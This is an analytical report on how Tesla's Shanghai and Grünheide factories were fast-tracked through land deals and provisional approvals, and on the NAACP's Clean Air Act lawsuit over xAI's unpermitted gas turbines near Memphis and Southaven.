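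Tesla told investors that it could meet the investment and tax targets even if it produced far fewer cars than it forecast. Caixin Global's *Tesla to Pay China $323 Million a Year in Taxes* (2019), a Bloomberg report, also found that the obligations were not onerous compared with the company's own plans. The deadlines were loose, and Tesla began production about two years before it had to. The targets and deadlines protected Shanghai against a company buying cheap land and leaving it empty, but they do not explain why Tesla built so fast.

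### The Megafactory and the published clock

Tesla's second plant in Lingang, the Shanghai Megafactory, makes Megapacks, large batteries that store electricity for power grids. Its official timeline is even shorter than the car factory's. Tesla broke ground on 23 May 2024, and the plant formally went into production on 11 February 2025, less than nine months later, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory officially goes into operation* (2025).

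Tesla agreed with the district in April 2023 to build its Megapack plant in Shanghai and signed the land deal on 22 December, according to China Daily's *Tesla acquires land for megapack plant in Shanghai* (2023). District officials began using a "project service package" that month, which the Shanghai Municipal Government's *New Tesla Shanghai energy storage factory gets go-ahead* (2024) describes. Before the formal approval process starts, officials tell the company what each department will require and arrange the steps into one plan with milestones. The company can use the service while its investment plans are still uncertain, and it does not have to approach each department separately. Tesla received its construction permit on 13 May 2024, about five months after this work began.

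Early preparation saves time if it runs alongside design work that would take as long anyway. It also moves months of work to before groundbreaking, and the published figures leave those months out. The effect is visible when the two Tesla plants are timed from different starting points to the announcement of trial production. For the Megafactory, that announcement came on 31 December 2024, as CnEVPost's *Tesla completes construction of Shanghai Megafactory, begins trial production* (2024) reported from Xinhua.

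| Counting from | Car factory | Megafactory |
|---|---|---|
| Groundbreaking | 289 days | 222 days |
| Land contract | 371 days | 375 days |
| Agreement with the city or district | 470 days | About 20 months |

The Megafactory took over two months less than the car factory measured from groundbreaking, but almost exactly the same time measured from the land contract. It should have been much easier to build, since its investment was 1.45 billion yuan, about a tenth of what Tesla had pledged for the car factory. The announcements may have come some days or weeks after trial production began, but that would not restore the Megafactory's lead when measured from the land contract.

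Some official statements shorten the timeline further. The Lin-gang Special Area's own page, *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory officially goes into operation*, dates the first product to nine months "after acquiring the land", but Tesla had signed for the land almost 14 months before the product arrived. *Tesla secures major construction permit* (2024), from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, puts the permit less than three months after Tesla's agreement to locate in Lingang. That may refer to a later agreement, but the original one was 13 months old when the permit was issued. Tesla had planned to start building in the first quarter of 2024 and begin production in the fourth. It started building nearly two months late, and only trial production began by the end of the year.

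These bodies want to attract investors, and the district credits its own business environment for what it calls "Tesla speed". The contract and Tesla's filings are better evidence, because the contract binds both parties and shareholders can sue a company that misleads them. These documents establish the price, the deadlines and the loans, but not how long each approval would have taken for an ordinary company.

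Ivan Su, an independent analyst at the research firm Morningstar, partly supports the official account. He told Bloomberg Businessweek that he was surprised by how quickly the government had approved the project, and he saw the fast land purchase and the loans from state-owned banks as signs of Beijing's backing. He also called the build fast even by Chinese standards, but he was responding to Xinhua's figure of 168 days, so his remark does not independently confirm it.

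### What Shanghai gained and what hold it kept

The city described the car factory as the largest foreign-invested manufacturing project in its history. If it sold the land at half its value, it gave up about 970 million yuan. Tesla would pay that much tax in a little over five months if it met its tax target, but the city would take longer to recover the money because local governments share tax revenue with Beijing. City officials also wanted suppliers to gather around the plant and turn Lingang into a centre for electric vehicles. According to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*, the factory has localised 95% of its supply chain.

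The national government had a further interest in the factory, because full American ownership was good evidence that China was still open to foreign companies. Mcdonald (2018) noted in *Tesla secures land in Shanghai for first factory outside US* that Tesla signed for the land during China's trade dispute with the United States. In 2019 Beijing also exempted Tesla's cars from a 10% purchase tax, a benefit that had usually gone only to Chinese manufacturers. Monika put its value at up to about 99,000 yuan a car. The exemption helped Tesla sell cars but did not speed up construction.

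Shanghai's leverage over Tesla comes mostly from the land. Tesla needs the city's consent to change the ownership of its Shanghai company, and the city or the zone's managers have the first right to buy the site if Tesla sells it. The district also assesses the factory every five years, with the first assessment due around the end of 2026, and the city can take back the site if the factory fails an assessment. Disputes over the contract go to Chinese courts. The banks also had leverage during construction, because the March 2019 loan ran for only a year and they could have declined to renew it just as production was starting.

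Tesla has since become more dependent on the site. The Shanghai factory supplied 851,000 of the roughly 1.63 million cars Tesla delivered in 2025, or 52%, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Shanghai Gigafactory powers over half of Tesla's deliveries in 2025* (2026). Using its powers would be expensive for the city, which would owe Tesla compensation for the buildings and lose the factory's taxes. The suppliers around Lingang would also lose their largest customer.

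## Building before final approval at Tesla's plant near Berlin

Tesla opened its first European car factory on 22 March 2022, 18 days after receiving the permit to build it. The plant is in Grünheide, a municipality of about 9,000 people in the German state of Brandenburg, 35 kilometres south-east of Berlin. Large industrial plants in Germany need a permit under the Federal Immission Control Act, which covers air pollution, noise and similar harms. Brandenburg's environment agency took 26 months to decide on Tesla's application. During that time, Tesla legally built most of the plant under 19 provisional approvals.

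### What section 8a allows

Under section 8a of the Act, a company that has applied for a permit can ask to start building before the decision. Teßmer (2023), in *Spannungsverhältnis zwischen vorzeitigem Maßnahmebeginn und effektivem Rechtsschutz*, reproduces the wording that applied to Tesla, which set three conditions:

- The authority can expect to grant the permit.
- The public or the company has a good reason to want an early start.
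- The company promises to pay for any damage the work causes and, if the authority refuses the permit, to return the site to its earlier state.

When a company meets all three conditions, the authority should normally agree. The company can easily find a good reason, because a clear saving of time can be enough, according to LAI's *Verfahrensbeschleunigung durch Teilgenehmigung und vorzeitigen Beginn* (2026), guidance from a joint body of federal and state environment officials.

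The forecast is more demanding, since officials have to find it more likely than not that the whole plant will qualify for a permit. They need the essential documents and at least a preliminary opinion from every authority with a stake in the decision. They can accept unsolved problems if they think the company can overcome them, but the more the company wants to build early, the more certain the forecast has to be. They don't have to wait for the environmental review to finish, but they should normally wait until the deadline for public objections has passed. LAI allows an earlier decision if they already know what the objections will be or if the company could easily undo the work. The forecast doesn't bind the authority, which can still refuse the permit and revoke a provisional approval at any time.

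The duty to restore the site limits early work to what the company can undo. A company can demolish nearly any building, so in practice officials ask whether it could afford to, and they can demand a security deposit to cover the cost. Trees are harder to replace, but clearing a plantation that foresters would have harvested anyway can count as reversible, while clearing an old natural forest may not.

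Early work can include installing and testing machines, and some of the test products may be fit for sale. Regular production for profit cannot start until the permit is granted.

Building during the review saves at most the time that the review or the construction takes, whichever is shorter. It does not speed up the review. Each request for an early start gives the authority more to check, which LAI warns can lengthen a complex procedure.

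### From the announcement to the first cars

Brandenburg wanted the factory and had a site for it. Planners had reserved the land for industry about 20 years earlier, and BMW once considered building there, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Tesla's Berlin gigafactory will accelerate shift to electric cars*. The state government negotiated the sale of the land and, ten days after Elon Musk announced the plant, set up a task force of ministers, local officials and Tesla managers under the state premier, Dietmar Woidke. The agenda for one 90-minute task force meeting, Staatskanzlei Brandenburg's *10. Sitzung der Task Force Tesla am 26. Oktober 2020* (2020), lists the permit, the water supply, the zoning plan and the roads.

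| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2019 | Musk announces the plant |
| 3 January 2020 | The permit procedure opens |
| 13 February 2020 | The environment agency lets Tesla start clearing trees |
| 15 to 20 February 2020 | A court halts the felling |
| June 2020 | The agency publishes a revised application |
| 23 September to 2 October 2020 | Officials, Tesla and objectors discuss 414 objections at a public hearing |
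| 18 December 2020 | A court bars felling at the edges of the site |
| April 2021 | Tesla changes its application to include a battery plant |
| 1 June 2021 | The agency allows tests of machinery |
| July 2021 | Tesla's original target for opening |
| 22 November 2021 | A third public consultation ends, with 813 objections |
| 30 December 2021 | Tesla completes its documents |
| 4 March 2022 | The agency grants the permit |
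| 22 March 2022 | Tesla opens the plant |

The permit came 843 days after the announcement, according to Staatskanzlei Brandenburg's *Landesumweltamt erteilt Genehmigungsbescheid für Tesla-Autofabrik* (2022). In Shanghai, Tesla had delivered its first cars less than 18 months after signing its agreement with the city. Still, Clean Energy Wire called the Grünheide procedure extremely fast by German standards, since a single wind turbine can take several years to approve.

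The agency had to review a file of more than 23,700 pages in 66 folders, according to *Landesamt für Umwelt Brandenburg erteilt Genehmigung für Tesla-Fabrik in Grünheide (Mark)* (2022), a press release from the state's environment ministry, the Ministerium für Landwirtschaft, Umwelt und Klimaschutz. Fifteen authorities gave opinions. The decision was 536 pages long, and about 400 of those pages explained the reasoning and answered the objections. It imposed more than 400 conditions, including 113 on air pollution and 96 on drinking water, waste water and rainwater.

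Before final approval, Tesla had put up most of the buildings, installed much of the machinery and tested it by making up to 2,000 car bodies. It had cleared 164 of the 312 hectares of forest in its application. In exchange, it had to plant nearly 318 hectares of new forest elsewhere, and it had planted 97% of that by the time it got the permit.

### The objectors in court

On 15 February 2020, two days after the first provisional approval, the higher administrative court for Berlin and Brandenburg ordered the first halt. Tesla had to stop felling trees while the court considered an appeal by the environmental group Grüne Liga. Officials warned that the project could lose six to nine months if Tesla failed to finish clearing by mid-March (Nicola and Weiss, 2020, *A forest stands between Elon Musk and his planned Tesla Giga Berlin*).

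The court let the work resume after five days. It held that the agency could make its forecast before the deadline for objections, because it already had the full application and most of the first opinions from other authorities. The trees were plantation pines grown for cardboard, which made it easier to argue that Tesla could restore the site.

On 30 November 2020 the agency let Tesla clear about 83 more hectares. Grüne Liga and Naturschutzbund (NABU) sued to protect sand lizards and smooth snakes hibernating there. The local administrative court, the Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt (Oder) (2020), rejected the suit on 10 December. It found that most of both populations lived outside the site and that Tesla had taken enough care to catch and move the rest. On appeal, the higher court barred felling at the edges of the site but saw no reason to stop it elsewhere, according to Global Construction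 Review.

Two of Tesla's approvals, for installing machinery and for clearing trees, depended on a €100 million security for restoring the site, according to JURIST's *German court bars Tesla from clearing trees around site of first planned* (2020). The agency imposed another stoppage around New Year, reportedly because Tesla was late in providing the money, according to Auto-Medienportal. Tesla paid in January 2021.

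In June 2021 the two groups challenged the approval for machine tests, arguing partly that the agency had misjudged the risk of a serious industrial accident. The Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt (Oder) (2021) could not say which side was likely to win because there were too many complex questions to resolve. It let the tests continue because short trials carried far less risk than regular operation. It also criticized the groups for leaving earlier building approvals unchallenged and waiting until much of the plant was built.

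The higher court dismissed the groups' appeal in July, even though it agreed with several of their criticisms. It required them to show that the tests themselves threatened nature, which their statutes committed them to protect, and they had not done so.

Teßmer, a lawyer who used the Tesla case as his example in a talk on environmental litigation, argues that this arrangement weakens judicial review because judges examine a project only after the builder has already changed the site. In 1991 Germany's Federal Administrative Court expected the essential steps, especially public participation, to come before an early start. The law also uses the word "beginning", which some courts have taken to mean only the opening phase of a project, but Tesla's 19 approvals covered practically the whole construction.

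The two rulings on the tests support him. A group that challenged an early step had to show that the step itself was harmful. If the group was worried about how the finished plant would operate, it had to wait for the final permit, when refusal would mean demolishing a nearly complete factory. The objectors still kept Tesla out of the edges of the site for a time, and the agency had to answer their objections in its decision.

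### The water permit

Much of the site lies in a protected drinking-water zone, and opponents worried about how much water the factory would use in a dry region. Tesla reduced its planned water use by changing the heating and cooling systems, but it still expected to need 1.4 million cubic metres a year, according to The Berlin Spectator (2022).

Tesla depended on a local utility for the plant's water. Late on 4 March 2022, the day the factory received its permit, the administrative court in Frankfurt (Oder) found that the environment agency had approved extra water for the plant without giving the public a chance to comment. Tesla's own provisional approvals could not correct the agency's mistake. Brandenburg could suspend the ruling's effects while it corrected the procedure, and the factory opened later that month. A company that builds early can therefore finish a plant and still face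 a legal flaw in a separate approval that it does not control.

### Why the plant opened late

Tesla missed its target by about eight months. In April 2021, three months before the planned opening, it sent the higher administrative court a ten-page letter complaining about German permitting law and asking for priority for energy-transition projects, according to electrive's *Tesla unhappy with German permit approval process* (2021). The letter supported a climate lawsuit against the federal government by Deutsche Umwelthilfe, which later sued over the gas terminals at Wilhelmshaven.

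The state government blamed the battery plant for the longer procedure. Tesla added the plant late, so the agency had to repeat part of the consultation. The environment ministry also noted that Tesla had changed the project several times since January 2020. Arne Christiani, the mayor of Grünheide, attributed the delay to the project's complexity.

| Cause | What the record can measure | What remains open or disputed |
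|---|---|---|
| Official review | 64 days from Tesla's last documents to the permit | Why the agency had not decided in the six months after the first hearing |
| Litigation | 5 days without felling in February 2020, and at most 11 days across most of the site in December | How much extra care officials took for fear of losing in court |
| Late security | A stoppage around New Year 2021 | How much other work it held up |
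| The pandemic | An online consultation replaced a second hearing in person in 2021 | Its share of the six-month wait for the first hearing, and its effect on suppliers |
| Tesla's changes | About 8 months from the changed application to the last documents | How much of that time the agency would have needed anyway |

These periods overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the delay. For example, the pandemic's first wave and Tesla's revised application both fell between the deadline for objections in March 2020 and the hearing in September.

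For 2021, the evidence fits the state's explanation better than Tesla's. After Tesla changed the application, the agency had to publish new documents, collect objections and answer them, and Tesla did not complete the file until 30 December. The agency then took just over two months. Tesla's complaint is more plausible for the winter before, when the hearing was over and the battery plant was not yet in the application. Even then, the agency may have been waiting for documents from Tesla.

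The permit may not have delayed the opening. In *Übersendung des Abschlussberichts Anlagenprüfungen* (2022), a letter to the agency about its machine tests, Tesla maintained that it could not have started regular production at the beginning of March 2022 anyway. If so, getting the permit a few weeks earlier would not have let production start sooner. Tesla had a motive to write this, because it was defending the tests against the suspicion that they amounted to production. But Clean Energy Wire also listed construction delays among the reasons for the missed target.

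### State help with the risk left to Tesla

Any company that meets the conditions of Section 8a can use it. Tesla still received state help, because the agency let it build before final approval. The task force and the land sale also gave Tesla some of the state sponsorship it had enjoyed in Shanghai.

The early approvals probably saved Tesla between one and two years. The plant opened about 25 months after the first approval to fell trees. If Tesla had waited for the final permit and then built at the same pace, the plant would have opened in spring 2024. With the final design and permit in hand, Tesla might have built faster. At the pace of its Shanghai factory, which took about a year, the plant would have opened in early 2023. Both estimates assume that the permit would still have arrived in March 2022. It might have come sooner, making the saving smaller, because Tesla would have had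 more reason not to change its application if it couldn't build early, and the agency would have had 19 fewer decisions to write.

In return, Tesla bore the financial risk. The €100 million security was only about 2% of the reported €5 billion investment, but if the final permit had been refused, Tesla would have had to demolish the factory and replant the forest. Few companies could finance a plant on those terms, because a lender would normally want the final permit first.

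In practice, refusal was unlikely. Brandenburg's economy minister, Jörg Steinbach, publicly called it "very, very unlikely" during the review. The state stood to lose a large factory and thousands of jobs, and its interest in approving the plant grew as the buildings went up. Tesla was more likely to face conditions that required expensive alterations, or a long wait with the machinery idle.

### The expansion and the reform of section 8a

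In March 2023 Tesla applied to expand the plant, this time asking for a partial permit, which permanently approves one stage of a project. As with an early start, the authority must first find that the whole project is likely to qualify. For a partial permit, however, that finding is binding, so the builder takes less risk. In June the agency asked for missing information, including on smells from battery recycling, according to Tesla's *Ergebnisse 2. Vollständigkeitsprüfung* (2023).

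Tesla also wanted to clear about 100 hectares of forest beside the site for a freight yard and warehouses. Residents of Grünheide voted nearly two to one against that plan in February 2024. The vote wasn't binding, and in May the local council approved a smaller version.

Work on the plant itself continued despite the objections to the forest plan. The agency gave Tesla provisional permission for early expansion work in July 2024 and issued the first partial permit on 15 October (Landesamt für Umwelt, *Genehmigungsbescheid*, 2024). The partial permit came 19 months after the application, compared with 26 months for the original plant.

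The German parliament made early starts easier the same July. A company changing an existing plant, or building a new one on an existing industrial or commercial site, can now ask the authority to drop the forecast. Officials then check only whether the early work is lawful in itself, and they can approve it before the public consultation begins. The company must still promise to restore the site, and it bears the loss if the authority refuses the permit.

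The change removes the issue that Grüne Liga and NABU argued over in 2021. On such sites, objectors can no longer stop early work by showing that the finished plant is unlikely to qualify. In April 2025 the higher administrative court of Baden-Württemberg similarly ruled that land-use planning rules apply only to the final project and so cannot block the early work. LAI adopted that reading in its February 2026 guidance, where it also told officials to interpret "existing site" broadly. The reform suits expansions like the one Tesla is now making, but it would probably not have covered the company's original factory, because the land, though zoned for industry, still had trees on it.

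Brandenburg has kept its task force, which held its 42nd meeting in July 2026. At that meeting, Woidke credited it with enabling the factory to be built in record time and announced that Tesla planned 3,500 more jobs, according to Staatskanzlei Brandenburg's *Weitere Investitionen und Tausende neue Jobs* (2026). Some of those jobs are for full battery production, which Tesla had still not begun. In 2021, Tesla had accepted another round of public consultation on the car factory so that it could add the battery plant to its application.

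## Running turbines without permits in Memphis and Southaven

Tesla had written permission for each stage of its early work at Grünheide. Musk's AI company, xAI, had much less permission when it brought gas turbines to the Memphis area to power its Colossus data centres, which run its chatbot, Grok. It operated turbines without air permits in Memphis from 2024 and in Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi, from 2025. Local and state officials accepted that temporary turbines did not need permits. The NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, disagreed and sued the company. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in early 2026, but the court papers still use the old name.

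### When a gas turbine needs a permit

EPA sets national limits on pollution in outdoor air, and each state writes a plan for meeting them. Once EPA approves a plan, companies must follow it under federal as well as state law. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) administers Mississippi's plan. In Memphis, the Shelby County Health Department handles air permits.

According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), a plant like xAI's is a major source if it could emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog. Its potential emissions are calculated as if it ran at full capacity all year, unless an enforceable limit holds them lower. In areas that officially meet the national air quality limits, the owner of a new major source must use air modelling to show that the plant will not cause a breach of those limits before it can get a construction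 permit. Officials also decide how far the best available controls can reduce emissions, taking cost into account.

A second federal programme covers toxic pollutants such as formaldehyde, with a threshold of 10 tons a year for any one of them. Mississippi also requires permits for smaller stationary sources, with 15 kinds of exception. None covers temporary equipment, but one covers "mobile sources".

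Mobile sources include cars, trains and construction machines. Federal law has a related category, nonroad engines, which includes portable engines that stay in one place for no more than 12 months, such as a generator towed between building sites. xAI's turbines came on trailers, so a company could argue that they belonged in this category.

One weakness in the argument is that an engine does not count as nonroad if EPA's emission standards for stationary sources apply to it, and those standards cover all but small gas turbines. EPA defines a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability".

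Private parties must usually give the company, the state and EPA 60 days' notice before bringing a citizen suit, but they can sue at once if someone is building a major source of pollution without a permit. For violations of emission standards, EPA or the state can block the suit by bringing its own case and pursuing it diligently. A court can order the company to stop and can impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Almost all of that money goes to the US Treasury, so the most that the people who sue can gain is cleaner air.

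### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

The Memphis chamber of commerce announced xAI's first data centre, now called Colossus 1, on 5 June 2024. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, says in its timeline *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* that local officials had already spent months negotiating privately with the company.

xAI says it built Colossus 1 in 122 days. Musk announced at the start of September 2024 that the computers were running, which puts the start of the count in early May. An xAI subsidiary had leased the building, a disused appliance factory, on 22 March, so the time from lease to operation was nearer 160 days. The air permit came ten months after the computers started.

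The NAACP alleges that 16 turbines with a capacity of about 105 megawatts (MW) were powering the site by August 2024. Residents noticed them, and SELC asked the county that month for any permits. The health department had none, so SELC urged it to investigate. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines, but it kept adding turbines without a permit. By the end of March it had 35, with a capacity of 421 MW.

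The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) published aerial photographs of the 35 turbines in April. Memphis Mayor Paul Young replied that only 15 were running. Later that month, SELC took thermal images, which pick up hot exhaust, showing more than 30 running. Hundreds of residents came to the county's public meeting on the permit, and everyone who commented opposed it.

The county held that temporary turbines did not need a permit. It classed them as "nonroad engines", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s xAI Under Fire In Memphis Over Gas Emissions* (2025), which relayed CNBC's reporting somewhat loosely. xAI said it was following all the rules and called the opposition politically driven.

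On 17 June 2025, SELC sent xAI the 60-day notice for a citizen suit on behalf of the NAACP. xAI then removed the turbines that had no permit. A new substation had begun supplying the site in May, so the company may have been ready to give up some of them anyway. On 2 July, the county approved 15 turbines and limited them to 87 tons of NOx a year. According to the NAACP, the permit covered different turbines from the ones xAI had been running.

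SELC appealed on behalf of the NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green, challenging both the permit and the county's general policy of letting companies run temporary turbines without one. The local air pollution board heard seven hours of arguments on 15 December 2025. SELC reports that the county's decisions worried several members, but the board dismissed the appeals as moot, meaning a ruling would no longer have any practical effect. It therefore never decided whether xAI had needed permits for the turbines it ran without them for about a year.

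### The same method in Southaven

xAI's second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, needed its own power. On 16 July 2025, the day SELC filed its Memphis appeal, an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech bought the site of a former power plant in Southaven, about a mile from Colossus 2. Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, had told a public meeting that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at Colossus 1, the NAACP alleges.

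Mayo emailed MDEQ on 25 July to say the company believed the law allowed it to install turbines without permits. MDEQ agreed in a letter four days later, on the understanding that each turbine would stay on its trailer and leave within 12 months. The first three turbines arrived three days later.

| Date | Event in Southaven |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2025 | MDEQ writes that the turbines are exempt |
| 1 August 2025 | The first three turbines arrive |
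| November 2025 | Neighbours complain about noise |
| 11 December 2025 | xAI's consultants report 18 turbines running and nine more on the way |
| 9 January 2026 | EPA revises its turbine rule |
| 14 January 2026 | xAI applies for a permit for 41 permanent turbines |
| 17 February 2026 | Hundreds of residents attend MDEQ's hearing |
| 10 March 2026 | MDEQ grants the permit |
| March 2026 | xAI adds six temporary turbines |
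| 14 April 2026 | The NAACP sues |

The state had known about the turbines since July, but without a permit application, nobody had to notify the neighbours or ask for their comments. SELC says the first public sign of the plant was the noise complaints in November.

The plant had a capacity of 495 MW when it had 27 turbines. Lawyers for the NAACP had counted 59 turbines by June 2026 (Meyer, 2026, *Community health is at risk as Trump admin defends illegal xAI pollution*). In October, Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) put the number at 69. The plaintiffs say each large unit weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two semi-trailers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. xAI also laid concrete pads and installed transformers and gas lines. The NAACP argues that xAI would not have spent so much on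 this infrastructure if it planned to leave within a year.

EPA's January rule, which revised the emission standards for new turbines, weakened xAI's argument. According to SELC, the agency stated in the rule that even portable or temporary turbines need permits. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* includes thermal drone footage from nearly two weeks later that shows Southaven turbines still running without permits. EPA did not bring a case against xAI, and MDEQ did not change its position.

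The permit for 41 turbines covers a separate, permanent 1,200 MW plant on the same site, not any of the turbines on trailers. MDEQ issued it 55 days after the application and three weeks after a hearing at which nobody spoke in favour. The NAACP quotes emails between EPA and MDEQ staff about a "rush to get this permit finalized". SELC has appealed against this permit as well, arguing that it relies on faulty data.

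MDEQ's 12-month limit for the earliest turbines ran out in August 2026. Mississippi Today reported that the agency gave some of them another five months because the permanent turbines were late. The limit had been one of MDEQ's two reasons for treating the turbines as exempt, and the extension makes it hard to regard them as temporary.

### What the turbines emit

Nearly all the published estimates come from the NAACP and its lawyers. These estimates are of each plant's potential to emit over a full year, so actual emissions would be lower if some turbines stood idle. The estimated totals have risen as xAI added turbines. The NAACP published the estimate for 33 turbines in May 2026, when it asked for an emergency order. The figures for particles and formaldehyde at the larger plant come from IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

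| Plant | NOx, tons a year | Fine particles, tons a year | Formaldehyde, tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 temporary turbines | About 1,700 | About 180 | About 19 |
| 33 temporary turbines | 2,507 | 236 | Not given here |
| 59 or more temporary turbines | Over 5,300 | Over 400 | Over 47 |
| 41 permanent turbines | 423 (permit limit) | Not given here | Not given here |

On these figures, the first 27 turbines could emit about 3.4 tons of NOx for each megawatt of capacity, roughly ten times the 0.35 tons or so that the permanent plant is legally allowed to emit. The first figure is an opponent's estimate and the second is a legal limit that the same opponent considers unreliable, but the gap is plausible. Thirteen of the 27 turbines lacked selective catalytic reduction, which removes NOx from the exhaust, and the NAACP estimates that controls of this standard could cut their NOx by 90% or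 more.

xAI did install some controls. Its consultants told MDEQ that the smaller turbines were running with catalytic reduction and the larger ones with water injection, which lowers NOx by cooling the flame. The NAACP replies that voluntary controls are not the same as a limit that a court can enforce. A permit would also have required xAI to monitor its emissions, so there would be better evidence of what the turbines actually released.

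There is less evidence about the effect on people. SELC cites a TIME report on a study based on NASA data, which found that nitrogen dioxide, a component of NOx, rose 3% after xAI arrived in Memphis. A change that small could have other causes, such as weather or traffic. SELC also released a study by Empower Analytics that estimated the health damage from xAI's planned Southaven turbines at tens of millions of dollars, counting only fine particles.

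The area's air was already poor. Monitors in both counties recorded more ozone than the federal standard allows, although DeSoto County, where Southaven lies, still officially meets it. Nine schools are within three miles of the plant. One NAACP member, a nurse who lives less than a mile away, has worn earplugs at night because of the noise. In June 2026, residents filed a separate class action over noise and vibration, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

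Some of the gains went to the same region. Memphis's city council voted to spend 25% of the tax revenue from xAI on the communities closest to the company's sites. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote that xAI's $20 billion investment would create thousands of jobs and keep electricity rates from rising for other customers, as DeSoto County News reported.

### The arguments in the NAACP's lawsuit

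The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court on 14 April 2026. They allege that the companies built and ran a stationary source of air pollution without state permits, built a major source without the federal permit or the best controls, and broke the rules on toxic pollutants. They want the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits and to impose daily penalties. On 6 May they asked for a preliminary injunction, which would shut the turbines down while the case continues.

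xAI asked the court to dismiss the case on three grounds, which The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) lists. It argued that the turbines were mobile and therefore exempt, that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that citizen suits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional. In reply, the NAACP argued that Congress had clearly authorised such suits and that no court had ever ruled otherwise, according to MLex's *NAACP defends US case against xAI over air pollution* (2026).

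Mississippi sided with the company. It argued that the suit threatened its power to regulate its own environment, Hardiman reported in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines*. A state has considerable freedom in administering its air plan, but the NAACP contends that an agency cannot add an exemption to a plan that EPA approved without it. Under Mississippi's own rules, even a permit does not protect a company that breaks state or federal air law, so a letter calling a permit unnecessary is a weak defence.

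On 15 June, the federal government asked to enter the case as a plaintiff, alongside the NAACP, and then to dismiss it. No administration had ever done this in a citizen suit against a private company, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*.

Much of the publicity concerned national security. Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, said Grok was one of only three advanced commercial models suitable for critical work on secret and top-secret networks. He said it had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, part of the conflict with Iran. He warned that a shortage of power or computing capacity could severely affect the tools that military staff use.

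The legal argument did not depend on any of this. The Department of Justice (2026), in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, told the court that it did not need to review the government's reasons at all. The argument went in three steps:

- The Clean Air Act lets the government join any citizen suit. A plaintiff can normally drop a case before the defendant has answered it, so the government, once it had joined, could do the same.
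- Congress made federal and state agencies the main enforcers and meant citizens only to fill gaps. The government had considered this case and decided against enforcement, so it had left no gap to fill.
- The Constitution gives the president the power to execute federal law. Fines payable to the Treasury are part of that power, and a private group should not be able to seek them against the president's wishes.

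For the second step, the department relied on *Gwaltney*, a 1987 Supreme Court decision about a similar provision in water law. The court worried that citizens could seek fines even after EPA had found a violation, ordered the company to comply and agreed not to seek penalties itself. EPA had issued no such order to xAI, so the case is only partly comparable.

The department also pointed to the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government and lets the government dismiss those suits over the plaintiffs' objections. But Congress explicitly wrote that dismissal power into the statute, and the Clean Air Act has no similar provision.

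The constitutional point has more support. Several Supreme Court justices have questioned whether private parties should be able to seek public fines, and eight appeals judges raised a similar concern in a 2024 case against ExxonMobil. If higher courts adopted the government's view, administrations could gain a way to limit citizen suits under other laws too, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*.

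EPA said in January that temporary turbines need permits, but it later backed the motion to end the case. In July, to correct an apparent mistake in its filing, the Justice Department announced that EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, supported the motion (Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*).

### The rulings of October 2026

Judge Debra Brown told the parties in August that she intended to reject the government's motion. The government went to the appeals court before she had issued a written decision, but the court refused to pause the case. On 19 October she let the government join the suit but not end it. She reasoned that Congress had given the government one way to block a citizen suit, which was to bring its own enforcement case and pursue it diligently. She considered the national security concerns irrelevant to that question.

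Four days later, the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP in the same lawsuit, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026). The department asked Brown to declare that the case could not continue over the government's objection, repeating the argument she had just rejected. It also wants the NAACP to pay its costs.

On 30 October, Brown rejected xAI's own motion. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's plan, despite MDEQ's letter. She also upheld the NAACP's right to sue and found citizen suits constitutional. She wrote that people who bring these suits do so in their own name over harm to themselves, so they do not use the president's power.

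At this stage a judge takes the facts in the complaint as true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Brown has therefore rejected xAI's main legal defence without finding that the company broke the law. Some press reports went further. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026), for example, said she had held that the turbines were not exempt from the Act's permit requirements.

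| Question | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did xAI run turbines in Southaven without air permits? | Yes. xAI and Mississippi argue that it needed none |
| Does the exemption for mobile sources cover them? | No, under the ruling of 30 October, which xAI can challenge later |
| Can the government end the citizen suit? | No, under the ruling of 19 October, which the government wants to appeal |
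| Did xAI violate the Clean Air Act? | Undecided |
| How much do the turbines pollute? | The court has the plaintiffs' estimates but has made no finding |
| Must the turbines stop during the case? | No ruling reported |

A party normally can't appeal a refusal to dismiss a case until the case ends. On 30 November the government asked for permission to appeal sooner, arguing that the legal question could decide the whole case (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). The two October rulings have prepared the main issues for an appeal, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026).

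### How much time xAI gained

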